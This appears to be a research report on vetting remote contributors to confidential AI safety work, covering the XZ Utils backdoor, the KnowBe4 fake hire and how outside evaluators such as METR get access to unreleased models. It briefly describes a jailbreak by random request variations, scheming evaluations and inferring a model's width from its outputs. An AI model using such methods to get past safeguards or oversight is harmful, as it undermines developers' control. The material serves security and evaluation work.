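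People usually cite Rocco's 1998 paper, *Trust breaks down in electronic contexts*, for the finding that meeting in person first helps email groups to cooperate. The evidence in the 1996 report is thin. Only three groups had met beforehand, and Rocco describes the pattern without giving figures for how much each group contributed. The meeting also included an exercise meant to turn strangers into a group, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being in one room from the effect of getting acquainted.

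*Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (Bos, Olson and colleagues, 2002) compared four ways of talking and used many more groups. Sixty-six groups of three strangers, mostly students, played 30 rounds of a game called Daytrader, and the main comparison covers 62 of the groups. In each round every player had 30 tokens, worth a cent each. A token kept for private investment doubled in value. A token put into the common pot tripled, and the three players shared the pot equally, so each received one token from it.

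Each player earned 90 tokens a round if everybody contributed everything, and 60 if nobody contributed anything. If one player held everything back while the others contributed everything, that player earned 120 and the others 60. Every five rounds, the highest earner won a bonus of 90 tokens, which made it tempting to hold back a little. The groups could also talk every five rounds, either face to face, by video, by telephone or by text chat.

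The text groups earned significantly less than each of the others. The totals for face-to-face, video and telephone groups did not differ significantly, but face-to-face groups cooperated at a high level from the start, while video and telephone groups took longer to get there. Cooperation in the video and telephone groups also fell more between discussions, as one player broke an agreement and the others retaliated. Bos and colleagues call these patterns *delayed trust* and *fragile trust*. The video system had a separate screen and camera for each partner, so that players could almost look each other in the eye, but it worked no better than cheap conference telephones.

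In a companion experiment from the same laboratory, players could exchange purely social information, which Bos and colleagues had not allowed. Strangers who first got acquainted by text chat trusted each other nearly as much as people who had met, and even seeing a photograph helped a little. Together with Rocco's result, this suggests that an initial meeting helps in good part because people get acquainted, which they can also do online if somebody sets aside time for it.

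Perceived distance also seems to matter. In an experiment with video and instant messaging, Bradner and Mark (2002), in *Why Distance Matters*, found that people were more likely to deceive a partner they believed was in a distant city than one they believed was in their own. With the distant partner, they were also harder to persuade and, at first, less cooperative.

### Swift trust in global teams

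Research on teams with a shared project is closer to what SPAR does. In *Is Anybody Out There?*, Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner (1998) studied 75 teams of four to six people, with each member in a different country, that worked together for eight weeks. The teams began with two weeks of trust-building exercises, which measurably affected how members saw one another.

Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999), in *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, found signs of "swift" trust in a series of case studies of such teams. Members of a temporary team extend this trust before they have any experience of each other, because there is a job to do and they assume that everyone has a role in it. It lets a team start work on the first day, but Jarvenpaa and Leidner describe it as very fragile and temporary. Their case studies are descriptive, so they show that swift trust can occur but not how often.

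Later work suggests that trust matters more at the start than afterwards. Jarvenpaa, Shaw and Staples (2004), in *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust*, found that early on, a member's trusting beliefs directly raised their trust in the team and their sense of its cohesion. Later, trust only changed how much communication affected members' views of the team. This is somewhat reassuring for a SPAR mentor, because by the second month the team should have code and drafts to argue about, and first impressions matter less.

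### How far this applies to research

The games probably exaggerate how hard it is for a SPAR team to trust one another. Players know each other's first names, can gain a few dollars by cheating and don't have to meet again. Mentees work under their own names for months and hope for a recommendation. Bos and colleagues note that people usually don't behave opportunistically when the task gives them no reason to, and a SPAR project contains little worth stealing. A mentor has more reason to worry that a mentee will stop replying or turn out not to understand the statistics, and the games did not test for either. Rocco's players were also new to email, whereas people who volunteer for online research tend to be used to group chats.

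The games may well overstate how well trust would hold up in confidential research. A player who broke an agreement in Daytrader lowered the common pot immediately, so the others could retaliate in the next round. Copying a secret file lowers nobody's payoff, and the team may never find out. None of these experiments included a player who had joined under a false identity to do harm. The results apply best to ordinary people under mild temptation, which describes nearly all SPAR applicants but perhaps not everyone who would apply for access to an unreleased model.

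### Programmes that meet in person

MATS takes the same kind of newcomers but brings them together in person. In summer 2024 it had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, and the ten-week research phase took place in Berkeley. MATS is also more selective. Applying to it took yeedrag 22 hours, compared with nine for SPAR, and yeedrag had heard that MATS accepted about 8% of applicants.

MATS scholars do not seem to need to be in Berkeley for access to restricted material. A SPAR team with a large enough grant could have produced either of two papers that MATS lists with its 2024 cohort. One improves a method for finding interpretable features inside a network and tests it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, which anyone can download. The other gets past the safeguards of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by sending random variations of a forbidden request until one works, which requires only the ability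 to send a great many messages.

The better argument for meeting is about commitment, and it comes from Kairos, which grew through remote programmes. In 2026 Kairos took over a series of short in-person workshops and concluded that they were the best way it knew to get people who had already heard about AI safety to move into it full-time. It planned six between June and November, each with about 30 people. Kairos's own staff also work remotely and gather three times a year. MARS, a mentorship programme, starts in Cambridge and continues online, which is close to the sequence that worked for Rocco's groups.

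Even in AI companies' own fellowships, fellows often share an office but work with public material. Anthropic gives its fellows desks in Berkeley and London and about $15,000 a month for computing, but BusinessToday's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports that they work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. OpenAI asked for letters of reference for a fellowship that began in September 2026 and let fellows choose between an office in Berkeley and remote work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that all fellows, including those in the office, receive credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems.

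## XZ Utils and KnowBe4: impostors trusted at a distance

The experiments on online trust tested ordinary people who had a small temptation to cheat. In two cases from outside AI safety, people set out to deceive from the start. One did two years of useful volunteer work on XZ Utils, a widely used piece of software, before planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in it. The other got a job at the security company KnowBe4 under a stolen name.

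### How Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and more than a decade later he was still maintaining the project as an unpaid hobby. The fullest account of what happened next is *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the programmer Russ Cox pieced together from mailing lists and code records.

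On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small patch. Several more followed, and Cox finds nothing wrong with them even in hindsight. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer, and Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy but said Collin should know his limits and hand over part of the project.

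Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably invented to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches. The pressure worked. On 29 June Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by 30 December, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly. As The Intercept (2024) explains, this meant Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval to add code.

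For another year Jia Tan kept doing useful work while preparing the attack. Jia Tan published the new releases, arranged to receive the reports of an automated bug-finding service, and moved the project's web page to an account Jia Tan controlled. Someone using the name Hans Jansen contributed an apparent speed improvement that the backdoor later needed. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan hid the backdoor among files that looked like test data, and published a release containing it the next day. On certain Linux systems the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. Jia Tan then lobbied a Fedora developer to adopt the new version, and Jansen returned to press Debian to do the same.

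Andres Freund found the backdoor by accident while working on the database Postgres. He was running speed tests and noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of computing power. In his public warning on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a refused login took about 0.8 seconds on an affected machine, compared with 0.3 seconds before. He also remembered an odd error from a few weeks earlier. He said he was not a security researcher, and on Mastodon, as AndresFreundTec, he wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences".

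He raised the alarm 34 days after the release, when the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. On 29 February, a developer had already proposed a change to another piece of software for unrelated reasons, and Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack.

### What a record of contributions proves

Jia Tan came close to being the impostor among SPAR's imagined newcomers, the one who never missed a deadline. The record correctly showed that Jia Tan could program and would keep turning up, and the attack depended on both. It could not show why Jia Tan was doing the work.

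The XZ Utils attacker had to do more than two years of skilled work and maintain fake users who backed them up. That would put off almost any thief or vandal, but a government or a rich criminal group could do it if the prize were large enough. Accounts published at the time did not identify the attacker. Cox says this appears to be the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. It was discovered by luck, though, so nobody can say how many others have gone unnoticed.

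Gradual trust failed here at the last stage, when Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval. A project can give a proven contributor harder tasks and still have a second person read every change. Collin had nobody else to review changes, which may be why the attackers chose him. An alignment project with one busy mentor is in a similar position.

Openness helped less than the maxim about many eyeballs suggests. One part of the malicious code was only in the release package, not in the public repository, and the rest was in test files that nobody had much reason to read. Openness did let Freund trace the fault to its source, but only after the backdoor had made him suspicious by slowing down logins, and copying a secret file causes no similar symptom.

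### The KnowBe4 hire

KnowBe4 trains companies' staff to recognise online fraud. In 2024 it advertised for a principal software engineer for its internal AI team and hired a man it knew as Kyle. Its chief executive, Stu Sjouwerman, published the first account, *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024), eight days after the company caught Kyle. *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, by KnowBe4 employee Roger Grimes (not the Grimes who made the leak estimates), is a longer account.

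Kyle passed every check. Various employees interviewed him in four Zoom calls and confirmed that he matched the photo on his application. He sent a copy of what looked like a government identity card. His references were very positive, though KnowBe4 had contacted them only by email. The background check, which mostly looked for past crimes, came back clear because he was using a real American's name and personal details without consent.

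KnowBe4 already knew about North Korean fake workers and had written about them in October 2023. According to Roger Grimes, it expected them to avoid cameras and use invented identities, which its background check would catch. Kyle used a real person's identity and was happy to appear on video.

The seven checks (the four interviews, the card, the references and the background check) were not independent. If they had been, and each had caught half of all impostors, fewer than 1% would have passed them all. But the background check looked up the name that the applicant had given, and the interviewers compared his face with a photo that he had supplied. Nobody established that the name and the face belonged to the same person. In a follow-up three months later, *North Korean IT Worker Threat*, Sjouwerman (2024) explained that the card was a valid American one with only the picture changed.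 KnowBe4's contacts in the security industry told him that the forgery was better than those they had seen.

The interviews did assess work experience, as interviews usually do. Sjouwerman thinks the man on screen had very likely worked at the places on his résumé and done the work it described. Sjouwerman also saw no sign of AI in the interviews, although the personnel file photo was a stock picture with the man's face added by AI.

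Kyle gave a plausible excuse for having his laptop sent to an address not on his application. At 9:55 pm on 15 July 2024 someone switched it on and tried to install password-stealing software, which set off an alert. When security staff messaged him, he said he was fixing his router, then refused to join a call. They cut the laptop off at 10:20 pm. He could not have reached customer data, because new employees spend at least a week in training with access to little more than email and chat.

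Nearly all of this comes from KnowBe4, which has an interest in praising its own defences. But it admitted that its hiring checks had failed, which is embarrassing for a company that sells security advice, and it shared its evidence with the FBI and the security firm Mandiant.

KnowBe4 now phones referees and checks whether phone numbers are internet-based, as these impostors' numbers often are. It has also switched to an identity-verification company that matches faces with documents. Candidates must turn off background blurring on video, and a suspicious recruiter may ask someone who claims to live in Seattle to name a favourite restaurant there. The company sends laptops only to the address on the application or to a collection point that checks identity. Sjouwerman says this last rule alone would have prevented the incident.

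### Remote-worker fraud since 2024

Kyle was part of a large North Korean business that places skilled programmers in remote jobs abroad under false names and takes most of their pay, an estimated 85–90% according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Accomplices in the United States run "laptop farms", homes where they keep employers' computers switched on so that workers overseas can control them.

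In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Its April 2026 *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a single network that used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies and earned North Korea over $5 million. The two organisers received prison sentences of nine and almost eight years.

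The latest figures come from October 2026. The FBI had searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas the month before and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged a group accused of placing workers at more than 70 companies and sending about $3 million to North Korea. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) notes that the Justice Department did not answer when asked whether the raids and the charges were connected. South Korean police disclosed their first case in the same month (The Korea Times, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, 2026).

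The $5 million comes to at most about $50,000 per company, which fits Roger Grimes's view that most of these workers just do the job and collect the salary. Some also steal. Between January and April 2024, a member of the April 2026 network got into the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and took technical data whose export the US government restricts.

Impostors usually want a salary, which is some comfort to online research programmes because an unpaid place on a SPAR project doesn't offer one. But an unpaid place that came with confidential models could attract someone who wanted the models. A programme offering such places might see fewer impostors than an ordinary employer does, but each would be more dangerous.

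AI tools have made the deception easier. In 2024, Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* reported that applicants were disguising their voices or changing their appearance on calls. In July 2026, eleven governments warned that North Korean workers were using AI to hide their identities. The security firm Huntress has described pre-recorded and AI-generated video in interviews, and answers drafted with ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. Another firm, Recorded Future, counted at least 22 invented personas and up to 60 applications a day from the groups it follows, according to ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*. Both firms sell protection against the fraud, so they have reason to stress the threat, but the governments' warning is consistent with their accounts.

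Better detection of fake video would be only a partial defense, because some of the faces are real. The FBI says that the operators increasingly pay Americans, often people short of money, to appear on camera and sit through interviews.

### Comparing the checks

Each check is good at stopping some kinds of impostor and shuts out some honest people.

| Check | Impostor it stops | Cost | Whom it wrongly shuts out |
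|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution record | One without the skill or patience to do the work | Months of a reviewer's time | Newcomers, and people whose past work is confidential |
| Video interview | One who cannot discuss the work or avoids the camera | An hour or so of staff time per candidate | Pseudonymous researchers, and people who speak the language poorly or have a bad connection |
| Identity document | One with an invented name or a crude forgery | A fee per person, and the risk of storing the documents | Pseudonymous researchers, and people whose documents the checking service cannot verify |
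| Reference from a known person | One whom nobody in the field has worked with | A phone call, and some of the referee's reputation | Self-taught people, and those far from the usual universities and companies |
| Meeting in person | One whose face does not match the document, or who lives somewhere else | Travel and staff time | People who cannot get a visa, afford the trip or leave family they care for |
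| Government clearance | One with a false past, or with hidden debts or foreign ties | Months of investigation, and a government sponsor | Most foreign citizens, and some people with relatives abroad |

A contribution record and an interview measure ability, which both impostors had. A good check of identity documents would probably have exposed Kyle, but Jia Tan never faced one. Open-source projects routinely accept help from people they know only by a username, so Collin had no particular reason to ask for identification.

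An identity check also helps after a betrayal, because a non-disclosure agreement can be enforced only against people whom the other side can find and sue. A contract signed by "Jia Tan" would have been worthless. People who pass a check can still be anonymous in public. For example, porby, who proposed the private research space, could show a passport to one trusted organisation and keep publishing as porby. This requires trusting that organisation with the name, and some people with good reasons for anonymity will refuse.

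References vary more than any other check because their value depends on who chooses the referee. Kyle supplied his own, and Kumar and Ens vouched for Jia Tan's usefulness in much the same way. A call to someone the vetting organisation already knew would probably have stopped Kyle, but it would not have stopped Jia Tan, because the obvious person to ask was Collin. On 20 March 2024, a month after the backdoor went in, Collin sent the Linux kernel developers a change naming Jia Tan as his co-maintainer. Cox finds no sign that Collin meant harm. A referee who has been deceived can give a sincere reference, which is more persuasive when the referee is respected.

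KnowBe4's staff differ somewhat on meeting remote employees in person. Roger Grimes advises that, where possible, a colleague or agent should meet every remote employee and look at an official document. Sjouwerman said the firm would not require in-person interviews for every job, because the process "will not scale" and he knew of impostors who had evaded requirements to collect equipment or take drug tests in person. Sometimes a citizen completes the hiring process and then hands the work to somebody abroad, so a single meeting is weak evidence of who is doing the work a month later, and repeated meetings are stronger evidence.

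In research, the cost of meeting people in person depends mainly on how many of them need the sensitive material. At an assumed $1,500 a trip, meeting all 309 of SPAR's mentees from autumn 2025 would have cost about $460,000, while meeting only the four on one sensitive project would have cost $6,000.

Warning signs are easier to use than any of these checks, but they do more harm to honest people. Roger Grimes's list includes free email addresses, internet phone numbers, connections through a virtual private network (VPN), a thin online presence and messages sent late at night. Together these are some evidence against an applicant who claims to live in Ohio, but they also fit a privacy-minded volunteer in Nairobi whose teammates are in California. The list also mentions accents that do not fit the claimed background, although Sjouwerman warns that neither race nor accent shows that someone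 is a threat and that US law forbids choosing staff by race or nationality.

Even an accurate check for impostors would mostly flag honest applicants. Suppose a programme gets 6,000 applications, as SPAR did, and five come from impostors. A check that flags 80% of impostors and 2% of honest applicants would flag four impostors and about 120 honest people. This is tolerable if a flag leads to a phone call, as it does at KnowBe4, where a suspicious recruiter takes the case to the head of security. If a flag means rejection, the programme turns away about 30 honest people for each impostor it stops, many of them probably from the same few countries.

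A government clearance is the hardest of these checks to fake. In the United States, investigators go through police and financial records and may interview neighbours and former colleagues, who would notice an impostor. But a volunteer cannot apply alone, because an agency or contractor has to sponsor the application, and normally only citizens are eligible. Investigators also cannot predict whether someone will later change their mind about keeping secrets. Daniel Ellsberg had a clearance when he copied the Pentagon Papers, and so did Edward Snowden, who exposed the PRISM programme.

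KnowBe4 avoided harm after hiring an impostor because it gave him access to almost nothing worth stealing and monitored his laptop. An impostor as patient as Jia Tan would have finished the training week and done nothing suspicious until the restrictions were lifted, so monitoring needs to stay just as strict when access limits are relaxed over time.

### Leaks from inside the office

People who work on site under their own names also take secrets. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the computer systems the company uses to train its AI models. They said he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. None of the checks in the table would obviously have kept Google from hiring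 him, since he was who he claimed to be and could do the job.

An office makes some theft harder because colleagues and cameras are nearby and the employer controls the machines. Ding easily got around part of this. According to prosecutors, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the entrance to his building so that he appeared to be at work.

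## Testing unreleased models from outside the company

People who test unreleased models from outside the company usually lack the badge, desk and company computer that Linwei Ding had. METR and Apollo Research are third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the company whose model they test. Apollo Research specialises in *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Both organisations normally connect from their own machines, through an account that the developer opens before the test and closes after it. Because they handle some of the industry's most valuable material remotely, their agreements are a good guide to how much a company will share with people it cannot watch.

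### How a remote test works

The company and the outside testers first agree on terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the usual legal documents as NDAs, engagement letters and rules of engagement, which define what the testers may try. The company then gives the testers an account on its API, which lets them send questions to the model and receive answers while the model stays on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that shut off automatically, and logs of who connected and what they did.

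Outside evaluators can have access that customers do not. When a released chatbot fails to explain how to grow a pathogen, a customer often cannot tell whether it is unable to or is refusing as its developer trained it to. An evaluator may get a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, and permission to turn off the filters that screen questions and answers. Some evaluators can also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which helps them distinguish refusal from inability.

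After an evaluation, the company may have a say in what the evaluator publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain reports to companies for review and approval. A company with that right can remove a detail because it would help an attacker or because it is embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers for. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on the company's goodwill to test its next model.

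### Days instead of weeks

Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report less than a week in one place and one week in another, and they also report one week for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they are meeting the EU's AI law, calls for at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations.

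In one to three weeks, evaluators can run tests they already have and try well-known ways around a model's safeguards. They rarely have time to design a new test, to build the software that lets a model use tools, or to repeat a test that failed for a trivial reason. A model may therefore fail a dangerous task only because nobody had time to set the task up properly.

Companies have reasons to keep the testing window short. Their staff have to supervise the test, and a longer test may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators are testing something different from what the public gets. That last concern is fair, but it seems to be a better reason for a quick second test of the final version than for a hurried first test.

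Short windows also favour organisations with full-time staff, and volunteers would struggle to do this work even if the company trusted them completely. Four SPAR mentees working ten hours a week each would have a total of 40 hours in a one-week window, about as much as one full-time evaluator, and they would spend some of it learning to use the account.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time.

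| Level | What the evaluator gets | What this allows | What it tends to miss | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers and chain of thought, versions without refusal training, a switch for the filters, brief assurances about the company's own tests | Basic checks and a search for obvious weaknesses | Rare behaviour, and backdoors that respond only to a secret trigger | Working ways around the safeguards, or harmful answers from the unguarded version |
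| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each word, the filters' responses, and a detailed account of the company's test methods | More exact measurement, and drawing out abilities that safety training has hidden | Behaviour that shows only in the network's internal activity | The model's size and design, and recipes for removing its safeguards |
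| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus the network's full internal activity, the filters themselves, complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | A search inside the network for hidden abilities or deception, and a check of the company's claims against its records | Problems that arise when the company changes the model after the test | Parts of the model itself, training methods, and hazardous passages in test transcripts |

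AL1 already includes at least 20 business days, so the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time even for the lowest level.

An evaluator with AL1 access can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives one particular harmful reply once in every 10,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who asks 10,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 30,000 times to bring that chance down to 5%. At AL2 the evaluator can look up how likely the model was to choose each word of the reply and multiply the probabilities together, which gives the one-in-10,000 figure in a single pass. This saves a great deal of time, but it only works for replies whose wording the evaluator can write down in advance.

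The same numbers can reveal the model's design. A language model's last step turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible next word. If the internal list has 4,000 entries, at most 4,000 of the score lists can be mathematically independent of one another, however many the evaluator collects. Counting the independent ones therefore reveals the length of the internal list, called the network's width, which companies usually keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out such details from a model's outputs.

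The case for AL3 rests on work with open-weight models, in which researchers who could see inside the models found harmful behaviour they had missed when they only asked questions. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They think AL1 would suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a model that is a step change from its predecessors. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards, such as API access and NDAs, to deal with any that remain. They class it as the current state of the art, since companies have already offered outsiders several of its parts. However, they worked from public information, and companies may have given some evaluators more access than they have announced.

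More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A complete description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor that can only be found by inspecting the network, and an evaluator with three days does not have time to read a thousand pages of internal test reports.

Evaluators can do everything in AL1 and AL2 through an API, from anywhere the contract allows. Parts of AL3 could also work this way if the company built an interface that showed the network's internal activity but not its parameters. Charnock and colleagues mention on-site testing as the other way to limit the risk, along with document rooms, escorts and staff screening, which banks and drug manufacturers already use with their inspectors.

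### The RUSI taskforce's risk matrix

Whether a company grants deeper access depends largely on what it thinks could go wrong. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together evaluators, security specialists and AI company staff to identify the dangers of such access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents their work, drawing on 39 experts and three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google paid for the project, which covers only closed models and leaves out government testers.

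Hurel and colleagues describe seven categories of risk. *Model theft* means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights (the trained parameters) or by asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done the latter. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about a company's methods to build something similar. Hurel and colleagues cite the Google engineer's theft of files as an example. *Model manipulation* changes the model, for instance by planting a backdoor, and affects everyone who uses it afterwards. In a *jailbreak*, the user finds wording that gets past the model's safeguards without changing the model, and the effect ends with the conversation.

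The remaining three are familiar from ordinary computer security. *Accidental exposure* covers mistakes, such as the leak of Meta's LLaMA. *Credential compromise* means that someone steals an evaluator's login. In August 2025 thieves stole the access tokens of a chatbot called Drift and used them to copy large amounts of customer data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their sales software. *Access persistence* means that an account still works after the job is over. Hurel and colleagues' example is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of instructions open to the public, which looks more like accidental exposure. They treat *weaponisation*, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other seven.

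The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access an evaluator might have contributes to each of these risks. The kinds of access range from asking the model questions to changing its parameters. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means it helps significantly, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

The risk of theft is rated high when an evaluator can read the model's internals, because anyone who can copy all the weights has the model. The recommended safeguards include secure enclaves (described below), environments that block file exports, session logs, screening of the evaluator's staff, and contract clauses on intellectual property and data destruction. Limits on export are probably the most useful, because weights are large and test results are small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored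 at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Someone with an unrestricted gigabit connection could copy it in a little over two hours. If the company capped exports at one gigabyte a day, which is plenty for notes and scores, the copy would take almost three years.

The risk of a jailbreak by an evaluator who can only ask questions is again rated high, since a jailbreak requires only a conversation. The safeguards are a time limit on the testing, an agreed procedure for reporting weaknesses, and a contract that commits both sides to responsible disclosure. But finding jailbreaks is often what the company has asked the evaluator to do, and once the model is on sale any customer can look for them too. The additional risk comes mainly from the evaluator's list of working jailbreaks that the company has not yet fixed. How the evaluator stores its transcripts therefore matters more than how many questions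 it asks, and Hurel and colleagues call for evaluators to have policies on keeping and storing transcripts.

Hurel and colleagues judge permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, and asking questions or seeing evaluation results the least risky. They call their ratings indicative and open to reclassification. Most of their examples don't involve third-party testing. The closest is LLaMA, which Meta had given to approved researchers. The ratings are therefore informed opinion about what could happen. The matrix covers the risks of giving access but has no column for dangers that go unnoticed because an evaluator saw too little, a problem they discuss elsewhere. Google's funding does not make the ratings wrong, but a company that grants or refuses access has an interest in which of these risks are rated.

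Their list of safeguards includes a "secure handling environment", which could be a locked room or software, but it does not require evaluators to work on the company's premises.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's account of a 2026 exercise is unusually frank about what an evaluator has to concede. From 16 February to 16 March, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without their developers' knowledge. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its progress was. METR had black-box access to the models, but it received far more information than in a typical pre-release test. Because METR assessed each company as a whole, no product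 launch set the deadline.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date, told them this was a notice and not a request for permission, and made small changes in response to their comments. This was an improvement on the agreements that required METR to get its reports approved.

A company could also leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. The report names four companies, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and withdrew. If companies tend to leave when the evidence about them looks bad, an industry report will mostly cover those whose evidence looks good.

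The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction in the report only when it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. Readers cannot check METR's statement that its conclusions would have been the same without the redactions.

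METR also chose to hold back, explaining that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is hard to dispute while participation is voluntary.

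These concessions were probably worth making for a first attempt, because a stricter agreement might have produced no report. They would be harder to defend as a permanent arrangement, and METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Even with this confidential material, METR relied mostly on documents, answers and remote access, but one piece of evidence came from an exercise in which its staff worked inside Anthropic.

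### Secure enclaves

The terms of METR's pilot protected the companies' secrets, but evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions, they may end up in the training data for its next model and inflate that model's score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models. An ordinary API passes every question to the company in readable form, and if the company promises not to keep them, the evaluator has to trust that promise. The alternative is to send the weights to the evaluator, which requires the company to trust the evaluator.

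A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which two parties can run a joint computation without seeing each other's inputs. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that anyone can use to confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. Even if the owner of the data centre took the machine apart, they would find only encrypted data.

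Users also need to know which program is running inside. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs all the hashes in a report called an *attestation*. Remote users can compare these hashes with those of the software they expect, and send their data only if every one matches.

The standard illustration is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that compares two numbers, announces who has the larger one, deletes both and stops. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, and then sends in their balance.

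A test of an AI model works in much the same way, using PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both ask the enclave for its attestation and check it.
3. If necessary, each uploads a fake version of its material, so that the other can write code that will work with the real thing.
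4. The company uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its questions and the code that scores the answers.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may itself contain trade secrets. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code cannot either.

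*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between an AI company and a government tester. In 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Neither Anthropic nor the institute supplied anything secret. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's tests. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

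The trial showed that two organisations could complete the whole procedure, and that people were much slower than machines. It did not show that either organisation would trust the method with something valuable. The researcher could also see the model's design, which would be unacceptable for a commercial model.

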